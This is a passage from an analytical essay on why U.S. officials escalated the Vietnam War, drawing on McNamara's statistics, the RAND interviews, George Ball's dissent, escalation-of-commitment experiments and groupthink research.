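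Dell and Querubin found that hamlets scoring just below a line between two grades were bombed or shelled more often in the next quarter than hamlets just above it. The share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was about 5 percentage points higher, against an average of 28 percent. The hamlets on either side of the line had been similar before the computer calculated their grades. In the 1969 trial year, when the computer produced grades but planners did not receive them, falling below a line made no difference to the bombing.

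The bombing helped the Viet Cong. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance that a village had a guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, from a typical level of 38 percent. The chance that the Viet Cong's political organization was active rose by 25 points. The local government was 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and access to primary school fell by 16 points. The government became weaker in these villages, although Rostow had wanted "a ruthless projection to the peasantry" of its power. Bombing also lowered a hamlet's next grade, which made the hamlet more likely to be bombed again.

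The estimates have wide margins, and for guerrilla squads the results are consistent with an effect of anywhere from about 5 to nearly 50 points. They also apply only to hamlets where the grade affected the decision to bomb. Planners with good intelligence about an enemy base would have bombed it whatever its grade, and such strikes may have worked better. The study covers 1970 to 1972, after most of the advisers had left office, and does not examine the bombing of the North. Within these limits, it is much stronger evidence than anything McNamara had.

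Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between a Marine region and an Army region. The Marines put small units in villages and built schools and clinics, while the Army relied more on firepower. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there thought better of the Americans and of the Saigon government. The economists could not rule out that other differences between the two services explained these results. Enthoven's staff had been less impressed by the Marines in 1967, noting that fewer people in the Marines' region were secure at the end of 1966 than at the beginning.

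### The RAND interviews

McNamara did have evidence about what the enemy thought. RAND began its Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Project in 1964 and had interviewed about 2,400 prisoners and defectors by 1968. The first researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, told McNaughton how determined the insurgents were. Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on Soviet civil defense, took over the project around the start of 1965 and reached a more welcome conclusion. He told officials that air strikes and shelling were wearing down Viet Cong morale, and that villagers often blamed the guerrillas for attracting the bombs. McNamara expanded the project, and Gouré became a popular speaker among generals and officials who wanted to bomb more.

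Gouré's results show that the advisers could misuse interviews as easily as numbers. He had real evidence. Many of the men RAND interviewed had been hungry and frightened, and some said the bombing had made them give up. But people who had surrendered or been captured were a poor guide to those still fighting, and prisoners had reason to tell an American organization what it wanted to hear. Men who hated being bombed could also go on fighting. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, read the same interviews and concluded that the enemy would not break. A 1968 RAND study, which Dell and Querubin cite, found that Viet Cong volunteers were more likely than conscripts to have grievances against the government, such as the killing of a relative by its soldiers. If so, heavier firepower could produce volunteers as well as defectors.

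### Was counting the mistake?

Daniel Yankelovich, a pollster and market researcher, wrote the best-known criticism of McNamara's methods. In a 1971 article in Sales Management, which Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* quotes, he described what happens when people apply "the McNamara discipline" too literally. They first measure whatever is easy to measure, then disregard what is hard to measure, then presume it is unimportant, and finally say it does not exist. "This is suicide", he wrote. In a longer version, which Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* dates to 1972, Yankelovich accepts the first step "as far as it goes".

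Later writers called this the McNamara fallacy, but Yankelovich was writing about business. *The McNamara Fallacy*, from Sketchplanations, reports that he had once given Ford research on small cars, including what the cars meant to their buyers. Ford's managers kept the figures and threw out the part about meaning.

The fallacy describes Westmoreland's strategy well. The strategy depended on the enemy's willingness to go on fighting, which his officers could not count as they counted bodies. The fallacy is less fair to McNamara's own analysts, who were among the most quantitative people in the government but still considered what they could not count. In the spring of 1967 Enthoven's staff wrote that Hanoi was fighting "in the name of nationalism if not communism", and that the only hope was an equally patient nationalism in the South. Enthoven thought their draft still said too little about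 politics and psychology.

Pimentel (2025), an engineer and essayist, goes further than Yankelovich and argues that "even accurate metrics proved irrelevant" in Vietnam. This is true of bomb tonnage, which measured American effort. But analysts could also count which side started each fight, and those counts showed that attrition could not work. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later argued that the war had suffered from too little analysis. They were defending their profession, but they had a case, because their office was set up to work on budgets and did not examine Westmoreland's strategy closely until two years into the ground war.

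The choice of what to count did more harm than counting itself. Commanders measured success by body counts, which gave their men a reason to kill carelessly and exaggerate, but revealed little about whether the enemy could keep fighting. McNamara shares the blame because his eagerness for figures encouraged the military to supply them. His analytical skill therefore contributed to the failure, which fits Niebuhr's idea of irony, but it also exposed the failure while more than a year of Johnson's presidency remained.

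By then the main problem was that correct figures did not change the strategy. Enthoven's work helped McNamara resist the largest troop request, and in the summer of 1967 Johnson raised the troop limit to about 525,000, far below what Westmoreland had wanted. The Pentagon Papers cover this decision under the heading "Slightly More of the Same". Johnson still did not tell Westmoreland to stop fighting a war of attrition.

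## Why setbacks led to larger commitments

Enthoven's figures did not change the strategy in 1967, partly because Johnson and his advisers had come to consider how much leaving would harm the United States as well as whether they could win. That harm seemed to grow with every setback.

### The coup against Diem

In August 1963 forces loyal to Diem's brother Nhu raided Buddhist pagodas and arrested more than a thousand people. On August 24 Hilsman, by then head of East Asian affairs at the State Department, and two colleagues drafted instructions for Henry Cabot Lodge, the new ambassador in Saigon. Lodge was to give Diem a chance to remove Nhu. If Diem refused, Lodge could promise the generals direct American support while they replaced him.

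Kennedy, Rusk, McNamara and the CIA director were out of Washington that weekend. Ball went over the cable with Kennedy by telephone and cleared it, and other officials agreed because they thought the president already had. On Monday McNamara and Taylor were among those who objected, but Kennedy let the instructions stand.

On August 29, five days after the first cable, Lodge cabled that there was "no respectable turning back" from overthrowing Diem, partly because American prestige was already publicly committed. The generals had not yet moved, and they soon called off that attempt.

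In October Washington suspended some of its aid to Diem, which encouraged the generals to try again. Lucien Conein, a CIA officer who had known several of them for years, spent November 1 at their headquarters with about $42,000 in cash. The next morning soldiers killed Diem and Nhu in an armored vehicle. No evidence has emerged that any American ordered the killings. But in a note he dictated on November 4, Kennedy said his government must "bear a good deal of responsibility" for the coup, beginning with the August cable. The Pentagon Papers also concluded that American complicity "heightened our responsibilities and our commitment".

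Before the coup against Diem, an American president could have blamed him for losing the war. Once the United States had helped choose his successors, it could hardly abandon them for being weak. The new junta was very weak, and another general overthrew it within three months. Saigon went through several more governments by the middle of 1965. Hanoi's leaders decided in December 1963 to step up the war in the South.

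During 1964 Johnson's officials planned to delay sustained bombing until Saigon had a stable government. By January 27, 1965, Bundy and McNamara saw the lack of one as a reason to start bombing. In a memorandum quoted in The 60s at 50's *Wednesday January 27 1965* (2015), they told Johnson that waiting for such a government could lead only to "disastrous defeat". They said he could use more force or negotiate to save what little he could, and they leaned toward force.

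### McNaughton's percentages

The stated purpose of the war was also changing. According to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, McNamara had told Johnson that Vietnam was a "test case" of America's ability to help a nation resist a communist "war of liberation". In January 1965 he approved a statement by McNaughton that the real goal was to contain China, not to help a friend. By March 24, in a draft that Hostos Community College's *Proposed Course of Action re* (1965) reproduces, McNaughton had moved China into second place. He gave American aims these weights:

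- 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat, which would hurt "our reputation as a guarantor"
- 20 percent to keep South Vietnam, and then its neighbors, out of Chinese hands
- 10 percent to let the South Vietnamese enjoy "a better, freer way of life"

Taken literally, the weights give a score of 70 to a policy that only spared the United States humiliation, and 30 to a settlement that kept China out and gave the South Vietnamese a better life but humiliated the United States. By that scoring, the United States should go on fighting even if the war made life worse for the people it was defending.

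McNaughton also described how the United States should look if it lost. Other governments had to see that it had honored its promises, accepted danger, "gotten bloodied" and done the enemy serious harm. By this standard, American casualties were partly a benefit, because they would prove that the United States had tried. He listed ways to soften the effects of failure, such as telling the world that South Vietnam had been a uniquely hopeless case, or creating a diversion elsewhere, perhaps with an "anti-poverty" program for poor countries.

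This badly damages the claim that the advisers fought mainly for the good of the Vietnamese, but the draft is limited as evidence because McNaughton invented the percentages and was gloomier than most of his colleagues. The Pentagon's historians, in a passage from Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, noted that the fear of humiliation appears in countless memoranda from that spring and summer, though nobody else put it as starkly. The administration was also open about this motive. In his Johns Hopkins speech two weeks later, Johnson said that people from Berlin to Thailand relied on American promises.

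Protecting America's reputation as a guarantor could also serve an idealistic purpose. If West Germany and Japan were safe only as long as the Soviet Union believed American promises, a humiliating defeat might endanger many more people than lived in South Vietnam. McNaughton's draft is consistent with this kind of idealism, but it shows how little weight an adviser could give to the Vietnamese.

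McNaughton thought Washington could slow the bombing or change its stated purpose if the risks grew too high. He called these options "circuit breakers", but he could find none for ground troops. Once troops were in Vietnam, he wrote, it would be hard to withdraw them "without admitting defeat".

### McNamara's three options

On July 20, 1965, after a trip to Saigon, McNamara reported to Johnson that the war was going worse than a year earlier, when it had already been going worse than the year before. The bombing had not produced "tangible evidence" that Hanoi would negotiate reasonably. In the text printed in *McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara*, he offered three courses:

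1. The United States could withdraw on the best terms available, which would almost certainly be humiliating.
2. It could stay at about 75,000 troops and hope for luck. Its position would weaken, and Johnson would later have to choose between withdrawal and an emergency expansion that might come too late.
3. It could expand the war promptly and substantially while seeking talks. This would prevent defeat in the short run and offer "a good chance" of a favorable settlement later.

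McNamara recommended the third course. He wanted about 175,000 Americans in Vietnam by October, or 200,000 if South Korea did not send the troops it had promised. More troops, perhaps 100,000, might be needed in early 1966, and any deployments after that would "depend on developments". He also asked to call up about 235,000 reservists and to raise bombing sorties against the North from 2,500 a month to 4,000 or more. He thought about 500 Americans a month might be dying in combat by the end of the year.

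McNamara's trip probably did not decide the size of the request. The historian John Prados found that on July 9, before he left, McNamara told his staff to prepare to send the full ground force. The Pentagon's historians, quoted in Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson*, noticed that the figure of 63 additional battalions appeared in a July 12 paper and again in his July 20 recommendations.

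In the autumn of 1964, officials had placed the course they preferred, gradual bombing, between carrying on as before and bombing hard at once. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found that a product likewise gains buyers when it becomes the middle option in a range. McNamara's preferred course in July 1965 was the largest of his three, but it still looked moderate beside proposals outside his list, such as all-out bombing of the North. On July 27, Johnson described five courses to the National Security Council, ranging from massive bombing to withdrawal, and placed his own choice between those extremes. He sent the troops but refused to call up the reserves.

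The range of options made Johnson's choice look careful without showing that it would work. It also obscured how similar the second and third courses were. McNamara rejected the second because it would later force Johnson to choose between withdrawal and a larger war, but the third could lead to the same choice with more troops already in Vietnam, and within months it did. On November 30, after the first big battles between American and North Vietnamese regulars, McNamara recommended raising the number of American troops to about 400,000 by the end of 1966. He told Johnson there was an even chance that the United States would still face a stalemate in early 1967, at a higher level of fighting.

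McNamara had warned Johnson in July that the third course would make a later withdrawal "even more difficult and even more costly". In an earlier, blunter draft, apparently from the beginning of the month and reprinted in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, he wrote that troops, once committed, "as a practical matter cannot be removed", and that the war would be long. Ball gave Johnson a similar warning in *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, but drew the opposite conclusion. McNamara mentioned the growing difficulty of withdrawal as a drawback of his plan, but he did not estimate it or name a point at which the United States should stop.

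According to the Pentagon Papers volume *Phase I in the Build-up of U.S. Forces*, the debate that spring was really about objectives. Officials had agreed that the United States would neither leave nor accept a stalemate, and they had stopped examining that premise. It followed that a force of 44 battalions made more sense than the 17 they had settled on in April.

### How the cost of leaving grew

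A simple model shows why each step could seem reasonable. Suppose that leaving at the start would do 40 points of damage to the United States' reputation, on an arbitrary scale. A bigger military effort would do 10 points of damage but have a 30 percent chance of success, which would spare the United States the damage of leaving in defeat. The planners expect the effort to prevent 12 points of damage on average (30 percent of 40), which is more than the 10 it would cause, so they go ahead.

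If the first effort fails, the United States has made more promises and lost more soldiers, so the penalty for leaving in the second round is 100 points. The penalty rises to 200 points if the second effort also fails, and to 400 after a third failure.

| Round | Cost of leaving now | Cost of a bigger effort | Chance of success | Saving the planners expect | True expected cost of trying once more |
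|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 30% | 12 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 15 | 20% | 20 | 175 |
| 3 | 200 | 20 | 15% | 30 | 360 |

The last column multiplies the loss from leaving after a failure by the chance of failure, then adds the loss from the effort itself. In the first round, that is 70 percent of 100, plus 10, or 80 points. Leaving at once would mean a loss of only 40 points, and it is also the smaller loss in the other two rounds.

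The chance of success halves over the three rounds, but continuing looks better to the planners each round. The loss they expect to avoid by continuing exceeds the loss from the effort itself by 2 points in the first round, 5 in the second and 10 in the third. Their one mistake is to treat the loss from leaving as fixed when their own decisions keep increasing it.

These planners do not commit the sunk-cost error of counting past losses that no future choice can recover. Staw (1981), a psychologist who studied organizations, explained that under the usual economic rules only future costs and benefits should matter, but that people may also want to make up for past losses. Soldiers' deaths are not in themselves a reason to send more soldiers, because neither staying nor leaving will bring the dead back. Concern for credibility, however, is about the future, since it rests on a prediction of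 how allies and enemies will behave after a retreat.

In practice, the sunk-cost error is hard to distinguish from a sound judgment about the consequences of leaving. A president who says that withdrawal would betray the dead may be making that error, or he may be correctly predicting that voters will punish him for leaving after so many deaths. McNaughton's 70 percent figure was about credibility, so whether his argument made sense depends on how much damage a retreat would have done.

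### Does backing down damage credibility?

In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Johnson wrote that an American retreat would "open the path" to a third world war. He and his advisers remembered how Britain and France had given way to Hitler at Munich in 1938, and believed that an aggressor who won once would try again.

Several political scientists have found that governments pay less attention to such retreats than Johnson feared. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that when an adversary backs down, leaders tend to attribute it to circumstances rather than weakness. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in the 1930s and in the later crises over Berlin and Cuba judged threats by the other side's military power and its interests in the dispute, and hardly by whether it had kept its word before. The Soviet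 leader Nikita Khrushchev let several ultimatums over Berlin lapse, yet American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew.

Ted Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) is closer to the case of Vietnam. It examines what Soviet leaders and experts concluded from American defeats in poorer countries. The defeats made them more hopeful about revolutions in other such countries, but they seldom inferred that the United States would fail to defend Europe or Japan.

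Later research has given Johnson's view more support. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, compared many countries over time and found that those that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges. They pointed out that Press and others had studied crises that had already begun, whereas a strong reputation may have most of its effect earlier, by persuading a rival not to start one. Danielle Lupton (2020), in *Reputation for Resolve*, found that individual leaders also acquire reputations, which depend heavily on their early behavior. Johnson was a new president when the war began to go badly, so he had some reason to worry about the first impression he made.

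Backing down can invite challenges, but the damage depends on what other governments infer from the retreat. If the United States had left South Vietnam, a weak and divided client, they would have learned little about whether it would defend Germany. In 1975 communists won in South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, and Thailand asked American forces to leave, but the American alliances with Western Europe and Japan survived. Allies had also disagreed about the war in 1965. South Korea and Australia sent troops, Britain declined to, and France urged a settlement that would make Vietnam neutral.

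The advisers could reasonably have expected leaving to do some harm, but the evidence does not support giving that harm 70 percent of the weight. Concern for credibility was also a good reason to leave early, since the same defeat would do more harm after half a million Americans had tried to prevent it.

### Staw's experiment

In the 1970s, psychologists began to test whether people commit more to a failing course of action because they chose it themselves. Staw named his best-known experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), after Pete Seeger's protest song about a captain who leads his men deeper into a river. In the experiment, 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company.

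Some of the students chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that someone else had made the choice. Half of the students then read that the chosen division had improved over the next five years and the other had declined, and half read the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves, those who read that their division had done badly gave it 64.8 percent of the new money, or about $13 million. Those who read that it had done well gave it 46 percent. Bad news made less difference to students who had not made the first choice. Staw concluded that people commit more after a failure partly to justify their earlier decision.

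Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Armstrong and his colleagues ran seven versions with 365 students, using decisions about advertising and product design, and found little sign of the effect. In their first experiment, students put 57.8 percent of the money back into their original choice after bad news and 58.8 percent after good news. In an earlier repeat of Staw's own test, 96 people whose chosen division had then done badly gave it 46 percent of the money. Białek and colleagues (2021) also found no escalation among another 365 people, who put more money into the more promising project. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, a registered replication published in 2025, found "partial support" for Staw.

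Armstrong and his colleagues point out that Staw's students did not have enough information to calculate which division would earn more, so either choice was defensible. Even a successful replication, then, would not show that the students chose badly. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a simpler explanation for the effect of responsibility. They argue that people who choose an option usually like it better to begin with, while a group that inherits someone else's choice includes people who would have picked differently.

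The wider evidence suggests that escalation happens but has several causes. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined more than three decades of studies and identified concern for one's reputation as one factor. But Garland and two colleagues (1990) found that geologists became less willing to pay for more oil drilling as the number of dry wells rose. A geologist knows what a dry well means, but officials in Washington could blame a bad month in Vietnam on a lack of troops or a coup in Saigon, or read it as a sign that the enemy was desperate.

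Banks have tried to limit escalation by changing who makes lending decisions. *Banking on Commitment* (Gerry McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and new decision makers reduced further lending to failing borrowers. But some loan officers avoided this scrutiny by refusing to lower a borrower's rating, much as South Vietnamese province chiefs had protected themselves by reporting unfinished hamlets as complete.

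The advisers' careers only partly fit Staw's theory. Clark Clifford, who did not share McNamara's responsibility for the 1965 decisions, turned against sending more troops within weeks of taking over the Pentagon in March 1968. But McNamara, who had more to justify than almost anyone, had begun to doubt the war well before he left office. Nixon had made none of Johnson's decisions, yet he kept American troops fighting for another four years and warned in 1970 that the United States must not act like "a pitiful, helpless giant".

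## What happened to dissent inside the government

Before Johnson committed a large army in July 1965, several officials warned him or his senior advisers that a bigger war would probably fail. George Ball did so most often. As a lawyer in the 1950s, he had worked for the French government and watched its officials explain away one setback in Indochina after another.

### Ball's memoranda

On October 5, 1964, Ball sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a sixty-seven-page memorandum questioning the assumptions behind the plans to bomb the North. He rejected the usual comparison with Korea, where the United States had a United Nations mandate and was defending a stable government against an open invasion. He predicted that Hanoi, which had almost no air force, would answer air attacks by sending soldiers south, and that the United States would then need its own ground troops. Ball also thought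 a larger war would make allies doubt American judgment, which worried him more than their doubts about American promises.

The three men argued with Ball about the paper but did not pass it on. Johnson first read it in late February 1965, after Ball gave a copy to Moyers. By then Johnson had approved sustained bombing.

Ball next looked for a political settlement. In *George Ball -- Interview II*, Ball (1971) traced this effort to a meeting with Johnson on April 21, 1965, where the president heard another proposal for escalation. Ball and Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, drew up a plan for Saigon to offer amnesty to Viet Cong who stopped fighting and let them take part in elections. The American embassy in Saigon opposed the plan, and it went no further.

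At the end of June, Ball urged his colleagues to cut America's losses. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) then argued that the decision could not wait, because heavy American casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process". The United States would be too involved to settle for less than its full aims without humiliation. He thought humiliation more likely than success "even after we had paid terrible costs".

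According to the Pentagon Papers chapter that Famous Trials reprints, Ball proposed that Johnson cap American forces at the 72,000 men already authorized and restrict their part in the fighting. Johnson would also open talks with Hanoi on a ceasefire and a government of national union in Saigon that included the Viet Cong's political front. The Pentagon's historians thought Ball differed from his colleagues mainly in accepting a certain but limited humiliation to avoid a probable larger one. Rusk, writing the same day as Ball, called the American commitment "the principal pillar of peace throughout the world" and feared that abandoning it would almost certainly lead to a catastrophic war.

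Ball wrote to Johnson again in January 1966, during a pause in the bombing. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* argued that a bombing campaign "acquires a life and dynamism of its own". He warned that planes sent against more sensitive targets would meet more missiles and fighters, so the Americans would have to bomb missile sites and airfields to protect the planes. That would kill Russians or Chinese and draw their governments further into the war. Johnson told Ball by telephone on January 26 that he had read the memorandum, and he resumed the bombing five days later.

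| Ball's prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi would answer bombing with ground troops. | October 1964 | North Vietnamese regulars came south in growing numbers from 1965. |
| Heavy casualties would make it very hard to stop short of full success. | July 1965 | The United States fought until 1973 and then settled for less. |
| Public support would fall as casualties rose. | July 1965 | By October 1967 more Americans told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake than denied it. |
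| Bombing would spread to fuel depots, power stations, airfields and Haiphong harbor. | January 1966 | American planes hit the main fuel depots in 1966 and the power system and airfields in 1967. Nixon mined the harbor in 1972. |
| Sustained bombing would probably bring war with China in six to nine months. | January 1966 | China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to the North but did not go to war with the United States. |

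Ball's most alarming prediction, war with China, was wrong. He based it on the Korean War, in which Chinese armies attacked after Washington had decided they would stay out. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, which he quoted, came closer when it forecast that China would send engineers, supply troops and perhaps anti-aircraft units. Johnson also feared war with China and never invaded North Vietnam, and his caution may have kept Ball's prediction from coming true.

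### The meetings of July 21 and 22, 1965

On July 2 Johnson met his advisers to discuss papers by McNamara, Rusk, Ball and William Bundy, the last of whom wanted to delay further escalation. Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews report in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965* that McGeorge Bundy had advised Johnson the evening before to "listen hard" to Ball and then reject his proposal. According to the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, cabled him in Saigon on July 17 that the president had approved the plan for 34 American battalions. Johnson had therefore more or less decided before the formal debate began.

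The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* contains the handwritten notes that Jack Valenti, a White House aide, took on July 21. Johnson joined his advisers at 11:30 that morning and asked what had made a decision necessary, what the alternatives were, and whether anyone opposed McNamara's request for more troops. Ball foresaw "a perilous voyage", but promised to support the decision if Johnson went ahead. When Johnson pressed him for another course, Ball suggested letting the Saigon government fall apart and negotiating, though the communists would probably take over. Johnson complained that Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing an alternative, and told him to present one that afternoon. William Bundy later recalled that Johnson met privately with McNamara and Rusk during the break.

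The meeting resumed at 2:45. Ball said the United States could not win and could hope at most for a messy conclusion. He showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public opinion during the Korean War, and warned that mounting losses would create pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam. He said the least harmful way to leave was to make demands that Saigon would refuse, so that it would ask the Americans to go. He had "no illusions" that the South would then escape Hanoi's control.

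Johnson asked whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball thought it would be worse for the mightiest power in the world to fail against guerrillas. Bundy conceded that much of Ball's argument was correct, but called withdrawal "a radical switch without evidence that it should be done". He also said Ball had ignored the enemy's losses. Rusk doubted that casualties could be massive if, as Ball claimed, American soldiers could not find the enemy. Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared withdrawal to appeasement at Munich and pointed out that South Vietnam had good seaports.

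Most of these answers were about the harm of leaving and did little to show that more troops could win. That morning, Johnson had asked why Ho would not match another 100,000 Americans with another 100,000 men. General Wheeler put the chance that the North would send more troops at 50-50 and said larger enemy units would allow the Americans "to cream them". Two days later, an intelligence estimate called it "almost certain" that Hanoi would send enough men to counter the American increase.

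*The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring, 2015) recounts that Johnson met the Joint Chiefs of Staff on July 22 and asked them whether Westmoreland's request meant a new war and whether they were "going off the diving board". According to Valenti's notes, the commandant of the Marine Corps, Wallace Greene, expected the war to take five years and 500,000 troops. The Army chief of staff, Harold Johnson, said he believed Ho's claim that he was ready to fight for twenty years, but neither man advised withdrawal.

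That afternoon Johnson consulted another group that included two private lawyers, Clark Clifford and Arthur Dean. Clifford, an old friend, told him at Camp David three days later that he did not think the United States could win, and that the war might last five years and kill 50,000 Americans. At the National Security Council on July 27, Johnson asked each man in turn whether he agreed with the decision. By Johnson's account, each nodded or said yes.

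The cable of July 17 and Bundy's advice suggest that Johnson held the meetings partly to show that he had considered every view. But he had not settled everything, since Vance also reported that Johnson would try to push through a call-up of the reserves, and Johnson dropped the idea within ten days. Ball had little chance of changing the main decision from the start, and promising his support before making his case did not improve it.

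### The intelligence agencies

Ball drew on doubts that intelligence analysts had recorded for years. In October 1963 the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research found that the military's own statistics showed the war going worse since July. The Joint Chiefs objected, and McNamara asked Rusk to promise that this would not happen again. Rusk replied that his department did not issue military appraisals without seeking the Pentagon's views. That December, after Diem's fall, McNamara gave Johnson an assessment close to the bureau's.

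The CIA questioned the reasons for the war as well as its progress. In June 1964 its Board of National Estimates told Johnson that if South Vietnam and Laos fell, no other country in the region would quickly turn communist, with the possible exception of Cambodia. In September 1967 the agency's director, Richard Helms, gave Johnson a secret paper concluding that the risks of defeat were more limited than officials usually claimed. The paper was the strongest official challenge to the argument about credibility, but Johnson's advisers never had to answer it because Helms sent it only to the president. McNamara learned of it decades later.

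Analysts did not always support Ball, however. In July 1965 McNamara drafted a memo arguing for escalation, which quoted a CIA judgment that Hanoi would change its strategy only if it lost hope of an early victory and also suffered increasingly damaging attacks. The July 23 estimate offered some hope that heavier bombing of supply routes and fuel would limit large Viet Cong operations. State Department and Army intelligence dissented because the communists had repeatedly moved large loads over difficult country by primitive means. A president who wanted to escalate could therefore cite the same estimates as a doubter.

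### Hubert Humphrey

Vice President Hubert Humphrey argued mainly from politics, which Johnson knew better than any of his advisers. In mid-February 1965 he sent Johnson a memorandum he had prepared with Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau. Humphrey wrote that Americans would not support a long war whose purpose they did not understand. Johnson had just beaten Barry Goldwater, a Republican who wanted to escalate, and Humphrey warned that if Johnson adopted Goldwater's policy, his most serious opponents would be Democrats. He acknowledged that leaving Vietnam would be hard at any time, but called 1965 "the year of minimum political risk".

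Johnson told Humphrey that he did not need such memos and kept him out of most serious discussions of the war for about a year. Humphrey regained his place in early 1966 by touring Asia and publicly defending the policy on his return. His forecast proved accurate in 1968, when two Democratic senators, Eugene McCarthy and Robert Kennedy, ran against Johnson over the war. Humphrey became the party's candidate after Johnson withdrew, and lost narrowly to Nixon while still defending much of the policy he had warned against.

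Johnson may have punished Humphrey and tolerated Ball because Humphrey, as vice president, had his own supporters and could become a rival. Other officials could see how much the memorandum had hurt Humphrey.

### Thomson's explanation

James Thomson, who had also worked on East Asia at the State Department, left Bundy's staff for Harvard in 1966. His *Atlantic* essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) described how the government absorbed its doubters without silencing them.

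Thomson called one process the domestication of dissenters. Once Ball expressed doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given him a fair hearing. Johnson reportedly greeted Moyers, another doubter, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Thomson admitted that he enjoyed it when his own superior called him his "favorite dove".

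In the "effectiveness trap," officials who doubted the war persuaded themselves to stay quiet. An official who opposed too many decisions would lose influence, so he gave way on one to keep a say in the next. If he resigned, he would lose even a small chance of preventing something worse. This argument can be sound each time and still keep a person quiet for years. Thomson added that American officials, unlike British ministers, had no seats in a legislature to return to if they resigned.

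Expertise also disappeared as Vietnam became more urgent. Overworked senior officials took the issue over from specialists and read briefing papers in the backs of cars. Energetic "can-do guys" replaced the increasingly pessimistic experts. Thomson also saw the government assign doubters to defend the war, because they could talk to critics. A colleague who had dealt with Indochina since 1954 spent three quarters of his time on public relations. In 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and lost a fight to add a question mark to the title.

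Recordings of Johnson's telephone calls support much of this account. Herring quotes him telling Rusk that he thought Ball was loyal and liked hearing "the devil's side of it". Yet Johnson did not take Ball's proposal seriously, and said he would like to move him to the United Nations. Ball objected in his memoirs that he had never been playing a part, and wrote that Johnson called him a devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard about the arguments would not think the government was divided.

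Ball was also slow to dissent. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) points out that he helped enlarge the American commitment in the summers of 1963 and 1964, and calls his protest "too little, too late". That verdict undervalues the October memorandum, which he wrote before the sustained bombing began. But Ball kept his case inside the government, and he did not publicly attack the war when he resigned in September 1966.

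### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis drew on Thomson's essay for *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop testing their plans realistically. He expected this when the group was cut off from outside opinion, when its leader announced a preference early, and when its members had similar backgrounds and no orderly way of comparing options. Stress made it more likely, especially after a recent failure or when no one could see a better plan than the leader's. The group would then examine few alternatives, neglect risks and make no plans for failure.

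Janis listed eight symptoms, which fit the decision of 1965 unevenly.

| Symptom | Evidence from 1965 |
|---|---|
| A feeling of invulnerability | Weak. On July 2 Johnson asked McNamara whether even an all-out effort could assure victory. |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Moderate. Even Ball said he did not think the United States was in a bad moral position. |
| Explaining away warnings | Strong. Rusk dismissed the danger of massive casualties. |
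| A crude view of the enemy | Moderate. Wheeler thought Ho would be foolhardy to send a quarter of his forces south. |
| Keeping doubts to oneself | Moderate. Thomson described the habit, but Ball and Clifford spoke up. |
| A false impression of unanimity | Weak on July 21, when Ball dissented, but stronger on July 27, when Johnson asked each man to agree. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Strong for Humphrey, mild for Ball. |
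| Shielding the leader from bad news | Strong in 1964, when Johnson did not receive Ball's first memorandum. |

Roderick Kramer, who studied organizations at Stanford, reexamined the case in 1998 using records that Janis had not seen. He concluded that groupthink explained little of the Vietnam decisions. He thought Johnson had weighed the political consequences of each option, including the damage a retreat might do to his domestic program and his standing. Kramer called this "politithink". A president who reasons this way may hear every argument and still choose a bad war because he is also trying to protect his political interests.

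Experiments support only part of Janis's theory. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave groups of students a problem to solve, and varied how well the members knew each other and how the leader behaved. Groups whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but cohesiveness made no clear difference. In 1985 Carrie Leana also found that directive leaders reduced the number of options, but that members of cohesive groups held back less information than strangers did. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of ten government decisions, and linked the symptoms of groupthink more to faulty procedures than to cohesiveness or stress.

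Experiments in which students spend an hour on an invented problem are limited evidence about how a cabinet behaves, and historians who know that a decision failed may find signs of flawed decision-making more easily. Still, studies using different methods have found the effect of a directive leader, and it fits Johnson, whose staff knew which answer he preferred. In Charlan Nemeth's 2001 experiments, people produced more original ideas after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone they knew to be playing devil's advocate. If the same holds for officials, Johnson weakened Ball's sincere objections by treating him as a devil's advocate.

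### The case that Johnson chose

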